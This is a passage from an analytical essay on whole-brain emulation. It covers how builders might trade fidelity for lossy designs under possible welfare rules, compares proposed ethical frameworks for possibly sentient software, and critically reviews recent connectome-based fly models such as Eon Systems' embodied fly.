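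A builder could reduce an emulation's fidelity just far enough to avoid a welfare rule, because the settings that determine fidelity are adjustable. One way is to simplify the neurons. Detailed models divide each neuron into compartments, sometimes thousands of them, which are small sections whose electrical state the computer tracks separately. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that modellers can reduce the number of compartments with only a gradual increase in error, and that there is no established standard for how many are enough. Modellers can also store each number less precisely or update the model less often. Updating half as often typically halves the computation, but too long an interval between updates can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't.

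Simplifying the neurons would save little computation, because synapses account for 98% of it in the detailed model that the 2026 memo starts from. Deleting the weakest 50% to 90% of synapses would help more, perhaps cutting the computer memory needed by a factor of two to ten, though nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. But Linssen and Koene warn that missing synapses might erase or distort the emulated person's memories, as amnesia does.

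A more drastic simplification replaces populations of neurons with equations for their average activity. This removes most of the computation, and it might be enough for a laboratory that only wants to know whether a seizure spreads. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of such models, describes several studies that compare these models with networks of individual spiking neurons. It finds no single protocol for testing all the models, so a regulator would have no standard way to decide how much a model had lost through the simplification.

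Leaving out brain regions reduces the scanning, memory and computing an emulation needs. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an early forum thread on the economics of emulation, notes that people can keep much of their mental function after a stroke damages a small area, and infers that an emulation could also work with some parts missing. The effect depends on which region is removed. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, holds about 80% of the neurons in a human brain. An emulation without it would fall far below the 90% line but keep the whole cortex and the deeper circuits involved in emotion. A rule that counted neurons would exempt this emulation, even though it might well be able to suffer.

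Freezing the connections saves relatively little computing, since the memo estimates that long-term plasticity would roughly double the memory and computation each synapse needs. It saves more in research, because the builder doesn't have to discover how neurons change over hours and days. The memo estimates that this research would cost about $100 million if a million measurements of neurons are enough, and $5 billion to $10 billion if a hundred million measurements are needed. Nobody knows which is closer. The frozen copy might resemble the original for only seconds or minutes, but it could conceivably still feel pain from one moment to the next.

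A builder who wanted a system that learns could combine the frozen brain's wiring with ordinary machine learning. Eth notes that neuromorphic AI doesn't have to match a particular brain, so its developers can replace the parts they don't understand with other algorithms that do the same general job. TsviBT warns about this kind of gap-filling.

Emulating a generic brain doesn't require a complete scan of one person's brain or a volunteer willing to have their brain cut up. The emulation wouldn't have a particular person's memories and character. This approach would help a builder avoid a rule that protected copies of identifiable people, but not one that protected anything likely to be sentient.

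Distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model to imitate a larger one, could save the most. The memo cites an estimate that a computer could match the brain's mental work with about a thousandth of the computation a detailed simulation would need. This suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that an ordinary neural network could replace the emulation. If the brain divides neatly into regions, a developer could train a network on the activity of each one, which would provide a great deal of data. Training would be much slower if the developer could observe only outward behaviour.

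The memo's author guesses that distillation could reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months or years. To collect examples of that development, the developer might have to run the original emulation for just as long. At the central estimate, one year of emulated life would cost about $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times that speed. An emulated person would also have to live through that year to produce the training data.

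Distillation is an awkward way to avoid a welfare rule because the developer first needs a faithful emulation for the distilled copy to imitate. A rule that covered the emulation would apply throughout training, until the developer had the copy and turned the original off. Distillation would therefore appeal most to someone who wanted to run the copy for a long time afterwards.

### Changing an emulation to avoid regulators

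The forum thread makes an argument close to the hypothesis about welfare rules, but with different reasoning. It imagines a "Boss" who already controls a human emulation and can alter it easily. The Boss would want it to work faster, concentrate on its task, and not be stopped by "regulators, protesters or other outsiders". The Boss would also prefer a worker with no personhood, to whom nobody owed anything. After enough changes the emulation would be neuromorphic AI, so the thread concludes that a lasting economy of human emulations is very unlikely.

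This is an argument about incentives, with no evidence that anyone would behave this way. The Boss would also have good reasons to alter the emulation even if regulators did nothing, since speed and concentration are valuable on their own. In the choice model, the Boss already has a negative margin and so falls in the same group as the company selling AI labour.

The thread raises a possibility that the choice model omits, which is that engineers could change what an emulation found pleasant or painful by setting the number of receptors on its neurons. If a rule penalised distress regardless of fidelity, a builder might keep nearly all of a faithful emulation and remove only its capacity for pain. This could be cheaper than switching to a much cruder design. It would also alter feelings most directly, so it might damage human values more than deleting a much larger number of neurons elsewhere.

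The thread's author concedes that some people would want high fidelity. Someone trying to predict how a particular living person would react to events would have good reason to keep the emulation accurate, although the author thinks modified copies would be useful for some of the tests. That builder would have a positive margin, and a welfare rule might forbid the work altogether if it involved running the copy through unpleasant futures.

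### What a switch would cost in safety

A switch matters for safety only if the faithful project might have succeeded. The invented J-curve formula gave a finished faithful copy a safety score of 0.700 and the worst partial copy 0.285, or about 0.70 and 0.29. Suppose a faithful project has a probability p of finishing, and that if it fails, its partial results are as unsafe as the lossy model. Its expected safety is

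0.700p + 0.285(1 − p)

The lossy project scores 0.285 whatever happens, so switching to it lowers the score by 0.415p. Replacing brain-based designs with de novo AI would give a score of 0.500.

| Chance of finishing | Continue with the faithful project | Switch to the lossy model | Give up and build de novo AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.306 | 0.285 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.493 | 0.285 | 0.500 |

The switch lowers the expected score by about 0.02 if the chance of finishing is 5%, and by about 0.21 if it is 50%. Continuing is better than giving up only when the chance of finishing is above about 52%, so giving up is better in both rows. This comparison depends heavily on the score for de novo AI. Someone who rated it at 0.30 would see almost no difference between giving up and continuing with a 5% chance of finishing.

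The lower probability looks more realistic for a project that hopes to finish before advanced AI arrives. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes writes that people worried about AI risk, himself included, have traditionally seen emulation before AGI as desirable but unrealistic. They reasoned, much as TsviBT does, that somebody would probably use what researchers learned along the way to build brain-like AGI first. This is an argument that p is small, but it doesn't include a number.

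The projects most likely to switch are also among the least likely to produce a safe human copy. A laboratory testing epilepsy drugs on an emulated mouse has almost no chance of producing one, whether or not a rule makes it change designs. An uploading project has a better chance, but it is unlikely to switch because faithful emulation serves its goal much better than a cruder design would. Welfare rules would cause a serious loss only if some projects had a good chance of copying a person faithfully but were nearly indifferent between doing that and building something cruder.

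### What would break the model

The model treats each builder's choice as independent, which may be its worst simplification. If many drug-testing laboratories switched to lossy models, they would improve the tools for making them and might share the results. Lossy designs would then become more valuable to everyone. Faithful emulation might also become more expensive, because fewer laboratories would share the cost of scanners and software. An uploading project's margin could fall from 60 to 15, and the same rule would then be enough to make it switch. In a field of fewer than 500 people, a few departures could have this effect.

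The two designs may also be stages of one project. If TsviBT is right that partial emulations come first, a laboratory will already have a lossy model when it decides whether to build a faithful one. A rule would then make it stop earlier than planned, without changing direction. But a laboratory that had nearly finished a faithful emulation would have already spent most of the money and would compare only the remaining costs. Its margin would therefore be larger, and a rule would be less likely to change its plans.

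Researchers might respond before a rule exists. A laboratory that saw a 20% chance of a rule costing 20 would expect to lose 4, which is less than the original laboratory's margin of 5, so it would carry on. At a 30% chance, it would expect to lose 6 and might choose the lossy design from the start. A ban also wouldn't fit the model, because no builder could pay to continue. The uploading project would have to close, break the law or move to a country without a ban, and the model doesn't include the last two options.

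Finally, a welfare rule could favour faithful designs. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations at different prices and levels of fidelity, and worry that people who could afford only the cheapest would live with mental impairments, perhaps including disorders that don't exist in nature. They suggest legal minimums for fidelity, and say that operators could be liable if a low-fidelity simulation damaged someone. Such a law would make low-fidelity emulations more expensive without affecting faithful ones, whereas the hypothesis assumes that welfare rules burden faithful designs more. But the law would protect people who had been uploaded, so a company that trained a network on a few brain circuits could argue that it didn't apply to them because they had never uploaded anyone.

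## What proposed and existing rules would cover

Whether a welfare rule covers a network trained on a few brain circuits depends on the rule's trigger, the fact about a system that makes the rule apply. A law for uploaded people would probably miss such a network, but a law for anything that can suffer might cover it. Philosophers have proposed several rules for emulations and other possibly conscious software. Some of these would not restrict lossy models, as the hypothesis assumes, but at least one would restrict them more than it would restrict a faithful copy.

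### Rules based on resemblance to an animal

Sandberg's principle of analogy is the closest to the rule in the hypothesis. Under this principle, which BioEdge quotes, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A scientist who needs a good reason to hurt a mouse would need an equally good reason to hurt an emulated one.

The principle allows for "countervailing evidence", and Sandberg gave examples in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. If the model's electrical activity looked nothing like the animal's, the model would probably not be close enough to worry about. If the activity resembled an epileptic seizure, Sandberg thought consciousness would still be unlikely, but the case would be closer to worrying. The exception is sensible but easy to exploit. A network of simple units that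 never fire spikes has no electrical activity to compare with a mouse's, so its builder could claim the exception without running any tests.

The principle also has the same weaknesses as animal protection. As Ars Technica points out, even strict laboratory standards place few limits on what researchers do to invertebrates, so an emulated fly would get little protection. Schons expects flies to be among the first animals emulated, so the rules might not give researchers working on the earliest emulations any reason to switch to looser brain-inspired AI.

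The philosopher Jonathan Birch also reasons from animals but puts more weight on behaviour. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) suggests asking whether a system is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of whether it is sentient. A sentience candidate is a system whose sentience is a realistic enough possibility that ignoring it would be irresponsible. Birch counts insects, fish and mice as candidates, and would count an emulation of one if it showed the behaviour that made the animal a candidate. An emulated roundworm would only be an investigation priority, because that is how Birch classes the living worm. Birch accepts that sentience might depend on processes too small for an emulation to include, but doesn't think people should rely on that possibility.

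The relevant behaviour includes tending a wound, learning to avoid a place where something painful happened, and accepting some pain in exchange for something else. A frozen emulation can't learn to avoid a place, so it would lack at least one of these markers. A model trained on recordings of mice might show all of them, but Birch would probably discount the evidence. He cites robotic patients at Imperial College London that make pained faces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The faces are programmed mimicry, so they are not evidence of pain.

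Birch proposes licences for companies whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience. A licensed company would have to follow a code of good practice. It might have to justify its work to an independent panel, publish any markers of sentience it found and disclose how many candidate systems it was making. The licensing scheme would cover much more than the list of sentience candidates, and Birch admits that he has not worked out where to draw the line. A rule limited to the known routes to sentience would cover neuron-by-neuron emulations but miss language models, and widening it to include language models would bring in nearly the whole AI industry.

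### Rules based on the risk of consciousness

*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. Metzinger, a philosopher, fears an irreversible explosion of suffering in machines. Nobody can calculate the risk because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and Metzinger considers it unethical to take such a large risk blindly.

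The ban would apply to any machine, whether or not its makers had copied a brain. Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself so that it experiences states as its own, and be able to represent states as bad. It must also experience those states as real, without being able to notice that they are representations and step back from them. On this account, blocking any one condition would prevent suffering, but Metzinger does not claim that meeting all four guarantees it.

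Removing a mouse emulation's capacity for bad feelings would stop it from suffering, but the ban would still apply because it covers consciousness of any kind. Metzinger would prohibit deliberately creating artificial selves, however rudimentary. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that the proposal is unsound as formulated because it rests on a category error.

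The word "knowingly" creates a more practical difficulty. A laboratory that emulates an entire mouse brain can hardly deny having thought about consciousness, but one that trains a network loosely modelled on a mouse brain to steer a robot might never have considered it. Birch compares this to a drunk driver who believes he is driving safely but is still reckless. As written, the ban would favour the laboratory that thinks less about consciousness, which is probably also the one building the cruder model.

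Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, prefer five voluntary principles to a ban. They want organisations to assess how likely their systems are to be conscious, using properties that neuroscientific theories associate with consciousness. An earlier team that included Butlin listed 14 such properties. The principles do not exempt a model for being crude, and they are also meant for companies that do advanced AI research with no interest in consciousness.

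Butlin and Lappas would allow an organisation to develop a conscious system only if the work contributed significantly to understanding AI consciousness or preventing the mistreatment of conscious AI, and only with effective safeguards against suffering. Under this rule, the laboratory that tests epilepsy drugs could not build a mouse emulation that was likely to be conscious just to find a better drug. The project would also have to teach researchers something about conscious AI.

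Butlin and Lappas also borrow from animal ethics the idea of experimenting on simpler systems where possible. They hope researchers will identify conditions necessary for consciousness, so that companies can build useful systems that don't meet them. They openly recommend this design substitution as a way to prevent suffering, and it would work if the theories of consciousness behind it are right. But they wrote their principles for a different purpose, so the principles don't require a substitute for a human emulation to keep the person's values.

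One of their principles might reduce capability spillover from faithful emulations. They say a team that believes it has built a conscious system should generally not publish the full technical details, since others might copy the system and mistreat it. A team that judged its lossy model non-conscious would not have this reason for secrecy.

### Rules based on doubt

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) start from the premise that two beings can deserve different treatment only if they differ in some morally relevant way. They argue that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any such way and would deserve similar consideration. They also advise designers to avoid making AIs whose moral status is unclear.

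This advice would restrict systems in the middle of the fidelity scale more than those at either end. Few people would worry about a small maze network, and a complete and accurate mouse emulation has, at least for a functionalist, roughly the moral status of a mouse. A mouse cortex running without the rest of the brain is much harder to judge, so the advice counts most strongly against building that. A laboratory that followed the advice would have to move well away from such doubtful models. It probably wouldn't move toward faithful emulation, because anyone who believes that experience needs living tissue would still doubt that an emulation could feel. It would be easier to avoid doubt by building something that almost nobody thinks can feel.

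Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, want developers to delay any system with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally until they know how to treat it ethically. They note that coarse emulations and neuromorphic systems might arrive before detailed emulations, and their proposal could cover all three.

They illustrate this problem through the story of Emma, an imaginary human emulation built in 2080. Governments have banned AI models above a certain level, and a company turns to emulation partly because the ban doesn't cover it. Emma starts as an average of thousands of people's brain scans and barely functions. The company adjusts her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, by which time her mind resembles that of a person in a dream or a psychosis. The example shows that even a project aiming at a faithful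 copy might first run a great many damaged ones, which a rule protecting only the finished emulation would not cover.

The same two philosophers earlier proposed a strategy that would reverse the incentive the hypothesis describes. It would allow an advanced digital system only if engineers could in principle turn a normally functioning human into that system through gradual steps that preserve the fine-grained functional organisation. Developers would then monitor the system and keep it out of states that correspond to suffering in people.

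The test relies on an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace the neurons of someone looking at a red apple, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. If the final silicon brain saw green, a fairly small replacement must have changed the experience at some point. The surgeons could then make the person's experience flip between red and green by switching that part back and forth. Yet the person would keep reporting an unchanging red apple, because the chips and neurons work identically. It is hard to believe that a rational person could fail to notice this, so the silicon brain would probably see red too.

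A faithful human emulation passes this test, but a frozen or simplified one fails. Saad and Bradley therefore thought their strategy gave people a moral reason to prioritise whole brain emulation over other routes to advanced AI. But the test exempts systems too simple to be plausible candidates for consciousness, and they did not settle how simple a system must be to qualify. They also acknowledged that such a restrictive rule might never be adopted.

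### Five mouse models

The table applies these proposals to five systems. The first is a faithful mouse emulation, and the second is the same emulation with its connections frozen. The third keeps only the cortex and has no emotional circuits. The fourth has the wiring of a mouse brain, but its connection strengths come from training on a task. The fifth is an ordinary neural network trained to reproduce a mouse's behaviour. Most verdicts are interpretations, because the proposals rarely discuss partial emulations.

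| Proposal | Faithful | Frozen | Cortex only | Mouse wiring, trained on a task | Trained on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's principle of analogy | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Birch's sentience candidates | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear | Covered if it shows markers | Probably not covered |
| Metzinger's moratorium | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if the makers know of a risk | Covered if the makers know of a risk |
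| Schwitzgebel and Garza's advice | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Possibly covered | Probably not covered |
| The human-replacement test | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if plausibly conscious | Forbidden if plausibly conscious |
| Butlin and Lappas's principles | Covered | Probably covered | Depends on assessment | Depends on assessment | Depends on assessment |

If a mouse emulation counts as advanced, the human-replacement test forbids even the faithful one, because nobody can turn a normal human into a mouse while keeping the human's functional organisation. Of the human versions of the five systems, only the faithful one would clearly pass.

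The cortex-only model is hard to classify partly because it lacks a brainstem, the structure at the base of the brain that keeps a person awake and breathing. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, discusses a similar case: organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. People agree that a brain-dead human is not sentient, and current organoids likewise have no functioning brainstem, so Birch thinks scepticism about their sentience is appropriate for now. An emulated cortex would invite the same scepticism, but it would also be far more organised than today's organoids, in which Birch already sees worrying signs.

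No proposal clearly covers the network with mouse wiring and trained connections. This gap is a problem because a laboratory would probably choose this sort of system if it wanted useful abilities without the difficulty of measuring every synapse. The first link in the hypothesis is therefore plausible for this design under most of the proposals. It mostly fails for a frozen emulation, although a builder might expect that design to be an easy way to avoid the rules.

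### The law in 2026

As of December 2026, no country is known to have a binding law that protects software for its own sake. Laws on animal experiments protect living animals, and the European Union's AI Act regulates AI to protect people. The closest thing to a rule in force is a voluntary commitment, PRISM's *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, which adopts the five principles from Butlin and Lappas. Butlin and Lappas also suggest that investors and other funders could require these principles. A large funder that did so could change what laboratories build long before any parliament passed a law.

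The US states of Idaho and Utah passed laws in 2022 and 2024, respectively, that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws do not rule out welfare protections. Both also deny personhood to animals, yet both states still punish cruelty to animals. A legislature could protect an emulated mouse in the same way without calling it a person. The laws would matter more to a human emulation that wanted to own property or sue its operator.

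A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient. If a state passed such a law, a welfare rule that depended on sentience would be very hard to apply there, whatever neuroscientists discovered. A rule triggered by something more concrete, such as the use of brain scans, might still work.

Laws of this kind deny status to both lossy and faithful models, so they don't encourage anyone to choose a lossy one. They could even make faithful emulation more attractive to an employer who wanted emulated workers, since the employer would owe the copies nothing. The pressure the hypothesis describes would have to come from future laws or from funders.

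### Whether lossy models could suffer

A rule that drives researchers toward lossy models at least prevents suffering if those models can't feel anything, but if they can, it may only move the suffering to systems that nobody monitors.

Functionalists disagree about how much detail experience requires. Global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory of consciousness, requires rather little. On this theory, specialised systems for functions such as perception, memory and evaluation compete to put information into a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning information back to all of them. A model could keep this arrangement and discard almost everything about how individual neurons work. Engineers might even build parts of a workspace unintentionally, as Butlin and Lappas say happened with the AI design Perceiver, although a group including Birch examined it and doubted that it had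 the essential parts.

To suffer, a system must be conscious and its experience must feel bad. Butlin and Lappas discuss the suggestion that experiences feel good or bad when they contain an evaluation. Agents constantly evaluate their options, so on this view many conscious agents would also be sentient. A robot that rated some routes through a maze as worse than others would meet the evaluation requirement, but it would also have to be conscious, and a small navigation network probably isn't.

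The neuroscientist Mark Solms thinks that a conscious machine would instead have to maintain itself and balance several needs that it could not reduce to one another, as an animal balances hunger against fatigue. The cortex-only mouse, with no body and no drives, might fail this test. A much simpler robot that managed its own battery, temperature and damage would come closer to passing. If Solms is right, how closely a machine copies the brain is a poor guide to whether it needs protection.

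Other functionalists think the brain's fine details matter. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that diffuse electrical patterns across the brain help explain what experience is like, and that these patterns depend on the brain's chemistry. If so, simplifying the neurons could remove experience. But an emulation on ordinary computer chips might have no experience either, no matter how accurately it calculated what each neuron would do.

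An input-output functionalist, who thinks only a system's outward responses matter, would reach nearly the opposite conclusion. A network trained on behaviour would feel whatever a mouse feels if it responded as a mouse would in every possible situation. The frozen emulation is far more mouse-like inside, but it would have a weaker claim to feeling because it could not respond to what it had learned. Few philosophers hold this view, partly because a huge table of stored answers could in principle give all the right responses and would then count as feeling too. Matching a mouse in every situation would take an extraordinary amount of training, so a real behaviour model would fall short even by this standard.

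On the biological view, none of the five mouse models can suffer. Seth defends a view of this kind in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He argues that consciousness depends on being alive, and connects the brain's predictions about the body with the work living cells do to keep themselves going. If this is correct, a welfare rule for emulations would protect nobody, and no welfare benefit would offset any loss of human values it caused.

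Nobody can yet choose between these theories with much confidence, so a rule-maker has to consider how many systems a switch would create as well as how likely each is to feel. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory replaces 100 faithful mouse emulations, each with a 50% chance of being sentient, with 1,000 lossy ones, each with a 10% chance. The expected number of sentient systems rises from 50 to 100, and the new ones have no legal protection. The switch would still reduce suffering if each lossy model felt much less, but there is no particular reason to assume this. Metzinger points out that a system of low intelligence might suffer intensely. Gizmodo quotes a related warning that the first conscious machines could have all sorts of deficits and might experience them as suffering.

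Suffering in a lossy model would also be harder to recognise. A scientist could check whether a faithful mouse emulation was in distress by comparing its activity with that of a living mouse in distress. A network with trained connections might use the same wiring for something entirely different, which would make the comparison worthless.

### Ways to close the gap

The obvious fix is to base the rule on function. It could cover any system with, say, a self-model and the ability to represent its own states as bad, whether or not anyone had copied those features from a brain. The same test would then apply to the cortex-only mouse, the trained network and the faithful emulation.

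Such a rule would be open to all the existing disagreements about consciousness. It could cover tiny programs that technically satisfy a theory, and most of the AI industry if regulators interpreted it broadly. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of books by Birch and two other writers, warns of radical consequences if people give future AI systems the consideration that their abilities seem to warrant, especially if the systems are numerous and their interests conflict with ours. Legislators who foresaw those consequences might well decline to pass the rule.

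If a functional trigger accurately identified systems that can suffer, builders could avoid it by making systems that can't. That would be a success for welfare, but a human-derived model might lose its concern for others in the process, and the trigger would not prevent that.

Regulators could instead cover every model made from neural data. This would be much easier to check, since a laboratory knows whether it used a connectome or brain recordings, and no one would have to settle what consciousness is. The rule would cover four of the five mouse models, but not the one trained only on behaviour. It might also miss a network distilled from an emulation's outputs, unless it applied to every later model derived from the neural data.

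A rule covering everything built partly from brain data would burden a lot of harmless work, including the equations that predict how a seizure spreads and many medical devices that read brain signals. A strict rule could also discourage people from making or sharing the wiring maps that Byrnes thinks would help explain human compassion. Some developers would stop using neural data and build de novo AI instead. Birch points out that a broad rule does less harm when its demands are moderate. A seizure laboratory could tolerate having to register a model and answer a short questionnaire, but not a full ethical review.

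The choice model supports keeping the demands small and applying them to both designs. If the drug-testing laboratory had to pay $3 million to have either design assessed, the faithful option would be worth $9 million instead of $12 million and the lossy option $4 million instead of $7 million, so the laboratory would still build the faithful emulation.

Another way to keep the laboratory from switching to a lossy model is to make the faithful emulation cheaper to run humanely. Sandberg suggested to Ars Technica that emulations could have virtual painkillers much better than real ones, because an operator could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. If this cut the cost of complying with a rule for faithful emulations from $20 million to $3 million, the faithful emulation would be worth $9 million to the laboratory and the unregulated lossy model $7 million, so the laboratory would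 have no reason to switch. The operator could also restore the pain signals later, which would be impossible in a model built without pain circuits.

Painkillers would not relieve fear, confusion or unbearable monotony. They would also ruin some experiments, such as studies of chronic pain, which need the signals that painkillers remove. In a human emulation, suppressing distress for years could change what the person learned and cared about, gradually making the emulation a less accurate copy. Painkillers seem best suited to short procedures in animals, where an anaesthetic would be normal practice anyway.

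In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that protecting emulations depends mainly on well-designed institutions, and that several competing institutions would probably enforce protections better than one central regulator. Competition could make compliance cheaper, as rival certifiers developed faster tests and better ways of monitoring for distress. But laboratories could also choose the certifier with the narrowest definition of an emulation. A shared minimum standard that covered lossy models would limit this, but someone would have to set it for all certifiers, which would bring back some of the central authority that Chomanski hopes to avoid.

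## Brain models and brain-inspired AI companies so far

No country has welfare rules for brain emulations yet, so no laboratory can have abandoned a faithful design to avoid them. Today's brain models therefore show what researchers build when only money, data and their own interests limit them, and all of these models leave out something important. One company has raised more money for brain-inspired AI than the whole emulation field would receive in a decade at its current rate.

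### Models built from wiring maps

Researchers have had a connectome of the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades but still cannot emulate the animal faithfully. The most advanced attempt, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, is BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It reproduces a worm's basic movements, but its connections are fixed and it does not represent any particular worm.

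*From small brains to smart machines*, a review of how worm circuits could help AI, describes a simulation of this kind. The simulation models the shapes and connections of the worm's neurons, the muscle fibres of its soft body, and a natural environment for it to respond to. The review recommends the design as a reference for small, robust neural networks that could steer robots. The imaginary maze laboratory wants something close to this, and the review presents it as an ordinary benefit of the research.

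The fruit fly has a much larger brain, and its best-known model is much simpler. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using the real wiring of an adult fly. Each one is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them, and fires if the total gets high enough. Its voltage v and its input g follow two equations:

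dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how fast the voltage drifts back to rest, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how fast an input fades. When another neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upward if the synapse is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and returns to rest. These equations imply that a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so weaker inputs have to add up to trigger it.

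The team didn't train the model to do anything, and the 0.275 millivolts was the only number they were free to adjust. The wiring came from the connectome, the other constants from earlier work on flies, and software predicted from microscope images which neurons excite and which inhibit.

The model still gets a surprising amount right. When the team activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones, so the result depends on the wiring. The model also contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to mildly salty food. It predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the fly tasted something very sweet, and experiments on real flies confirmed both predictions.

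Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of their model's predictions, and 91% were consistent with their experiments. Many of these predictions were easy. In one large test, the team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the feeding tube moved. The model was right about 101 types, or 95%, but a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87%, because most types had no effect. More impressively, 10 of the 11 types the model predicted would move the tube did move it. Outside this test, 84% of the predictions were consistent with the experiments.

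The model's errors fit what it leaves out. Its neurons don't fire until something stimulates them, so neurons that inhibit others often have no activity to suppress. The model also omits neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act far from the synapse, and it failed to predict the role of one cell type that probably depends on them. It has no hunger or other internal state, and its connections never change.

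Internal states and chemical signals are among the features a builder might remove to avoid a rule about suffering, but these models already lack them without such a rule. Modellers have a good scientific reason to leave them out. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one can yet record every neuron's electrical activity, and that tracking neuromodulators and neuropeptides on a large scale is even harder. If a welfare rule passed and a fly model in 2035 lacked emotional circuits, people could easily blame the rule for a gap that already existed in 2024.

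### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body and released a video of a fly that walks around, cleans itself and eats. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly a research and demonstration platform and says the work mostly combines models that other people had already published.

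The system runs in a loop. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or imaginary dust settling on the antennae, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model, which in this version has about 140,000 neurons, then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

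Most of the visible behavior comes from the simulated body, which has 87 joints and controllers that other software had already trained to imitate a walking fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and that Eon's system simulates none of them. The system uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The video also shows activity in the visual system, which Eon calls "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

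According to the same critique, a short script could replace the entire brain model. If the script made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward, the video would look much the same. The model may still be useful, since Shiu and colleagues had tested it against living flies. But the video itself adds almost no evidence, because nobody can tell from it whether the wiring mattered.

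An experiment at the University of Washington makes the problem clearer. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues connected a simulated worm brain to the same sort of fly body. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful behaviour, to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking, and the training must have supplied whatever was missing.

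Srinivas Turaga, who helped build one of the models that Eon used, told The Transmitter that a random network might make the fly walk just as well. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Running the embodied fly with shuffled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did with the brain alone, would test Turaga's suggestion, but Eon's account includes no such comparison.

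It gives no accuracy score for the embodied fly either. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives the embodied fly 91% "behavior accuracy", but that appears to be the score of the brain model without a body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, which carries the company's announcement, gives the brain model 95%, which matches the test with 106 types of neuron. Neither number measures how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

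Eon acknowledges that its model largely lacks plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states. A real fly responds differently to a drop of sugar depending on whether it is hungry or well fed, but the simulated fly's appetite never changes. The model is a lossy, brain-inspired one that Eon hopes to turn into an emulation. At this stage, a regulator could hardly distinguish it from a model whose makers meant to leave it lossy.

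### The 2026 map of the male fly

In September 2026 a team from Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and Cambridge published a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that Eon's model lacks. According to Nexithon Technologies, the map has 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections, and checking the computer's tracing of the neurons took an estimated 44 person-years. Even so, only 40.1% of the connections have a checked neuron at both ends.

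The earlier map came from a female, so researchers could compare the sexes. They found 1,420 neurons specific to the male and 363 specific to the female. A model built from either map would therefore be wrong in places for flies of the other sex, even without counting differences between individuals.

Within days of the release, hobbyists were using the male nervous system to control characters in Minecraft, Doom and Super Mario 64. These were stunts, and they are open to the same doubt as Eon's video. But they show how quickly outsiders can start using the products of emulation research after publication.

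The map doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs or how its connections change with experience. A team that wants a working model has to get this information elsewhere, and if nobody has measured it, the easiest way is to train the model.

### Models that fill the gaps by training

TsviBT warns that training an incomplete brain model will make it more capable without making it much more like the brain. Existing models only partly support this claim.

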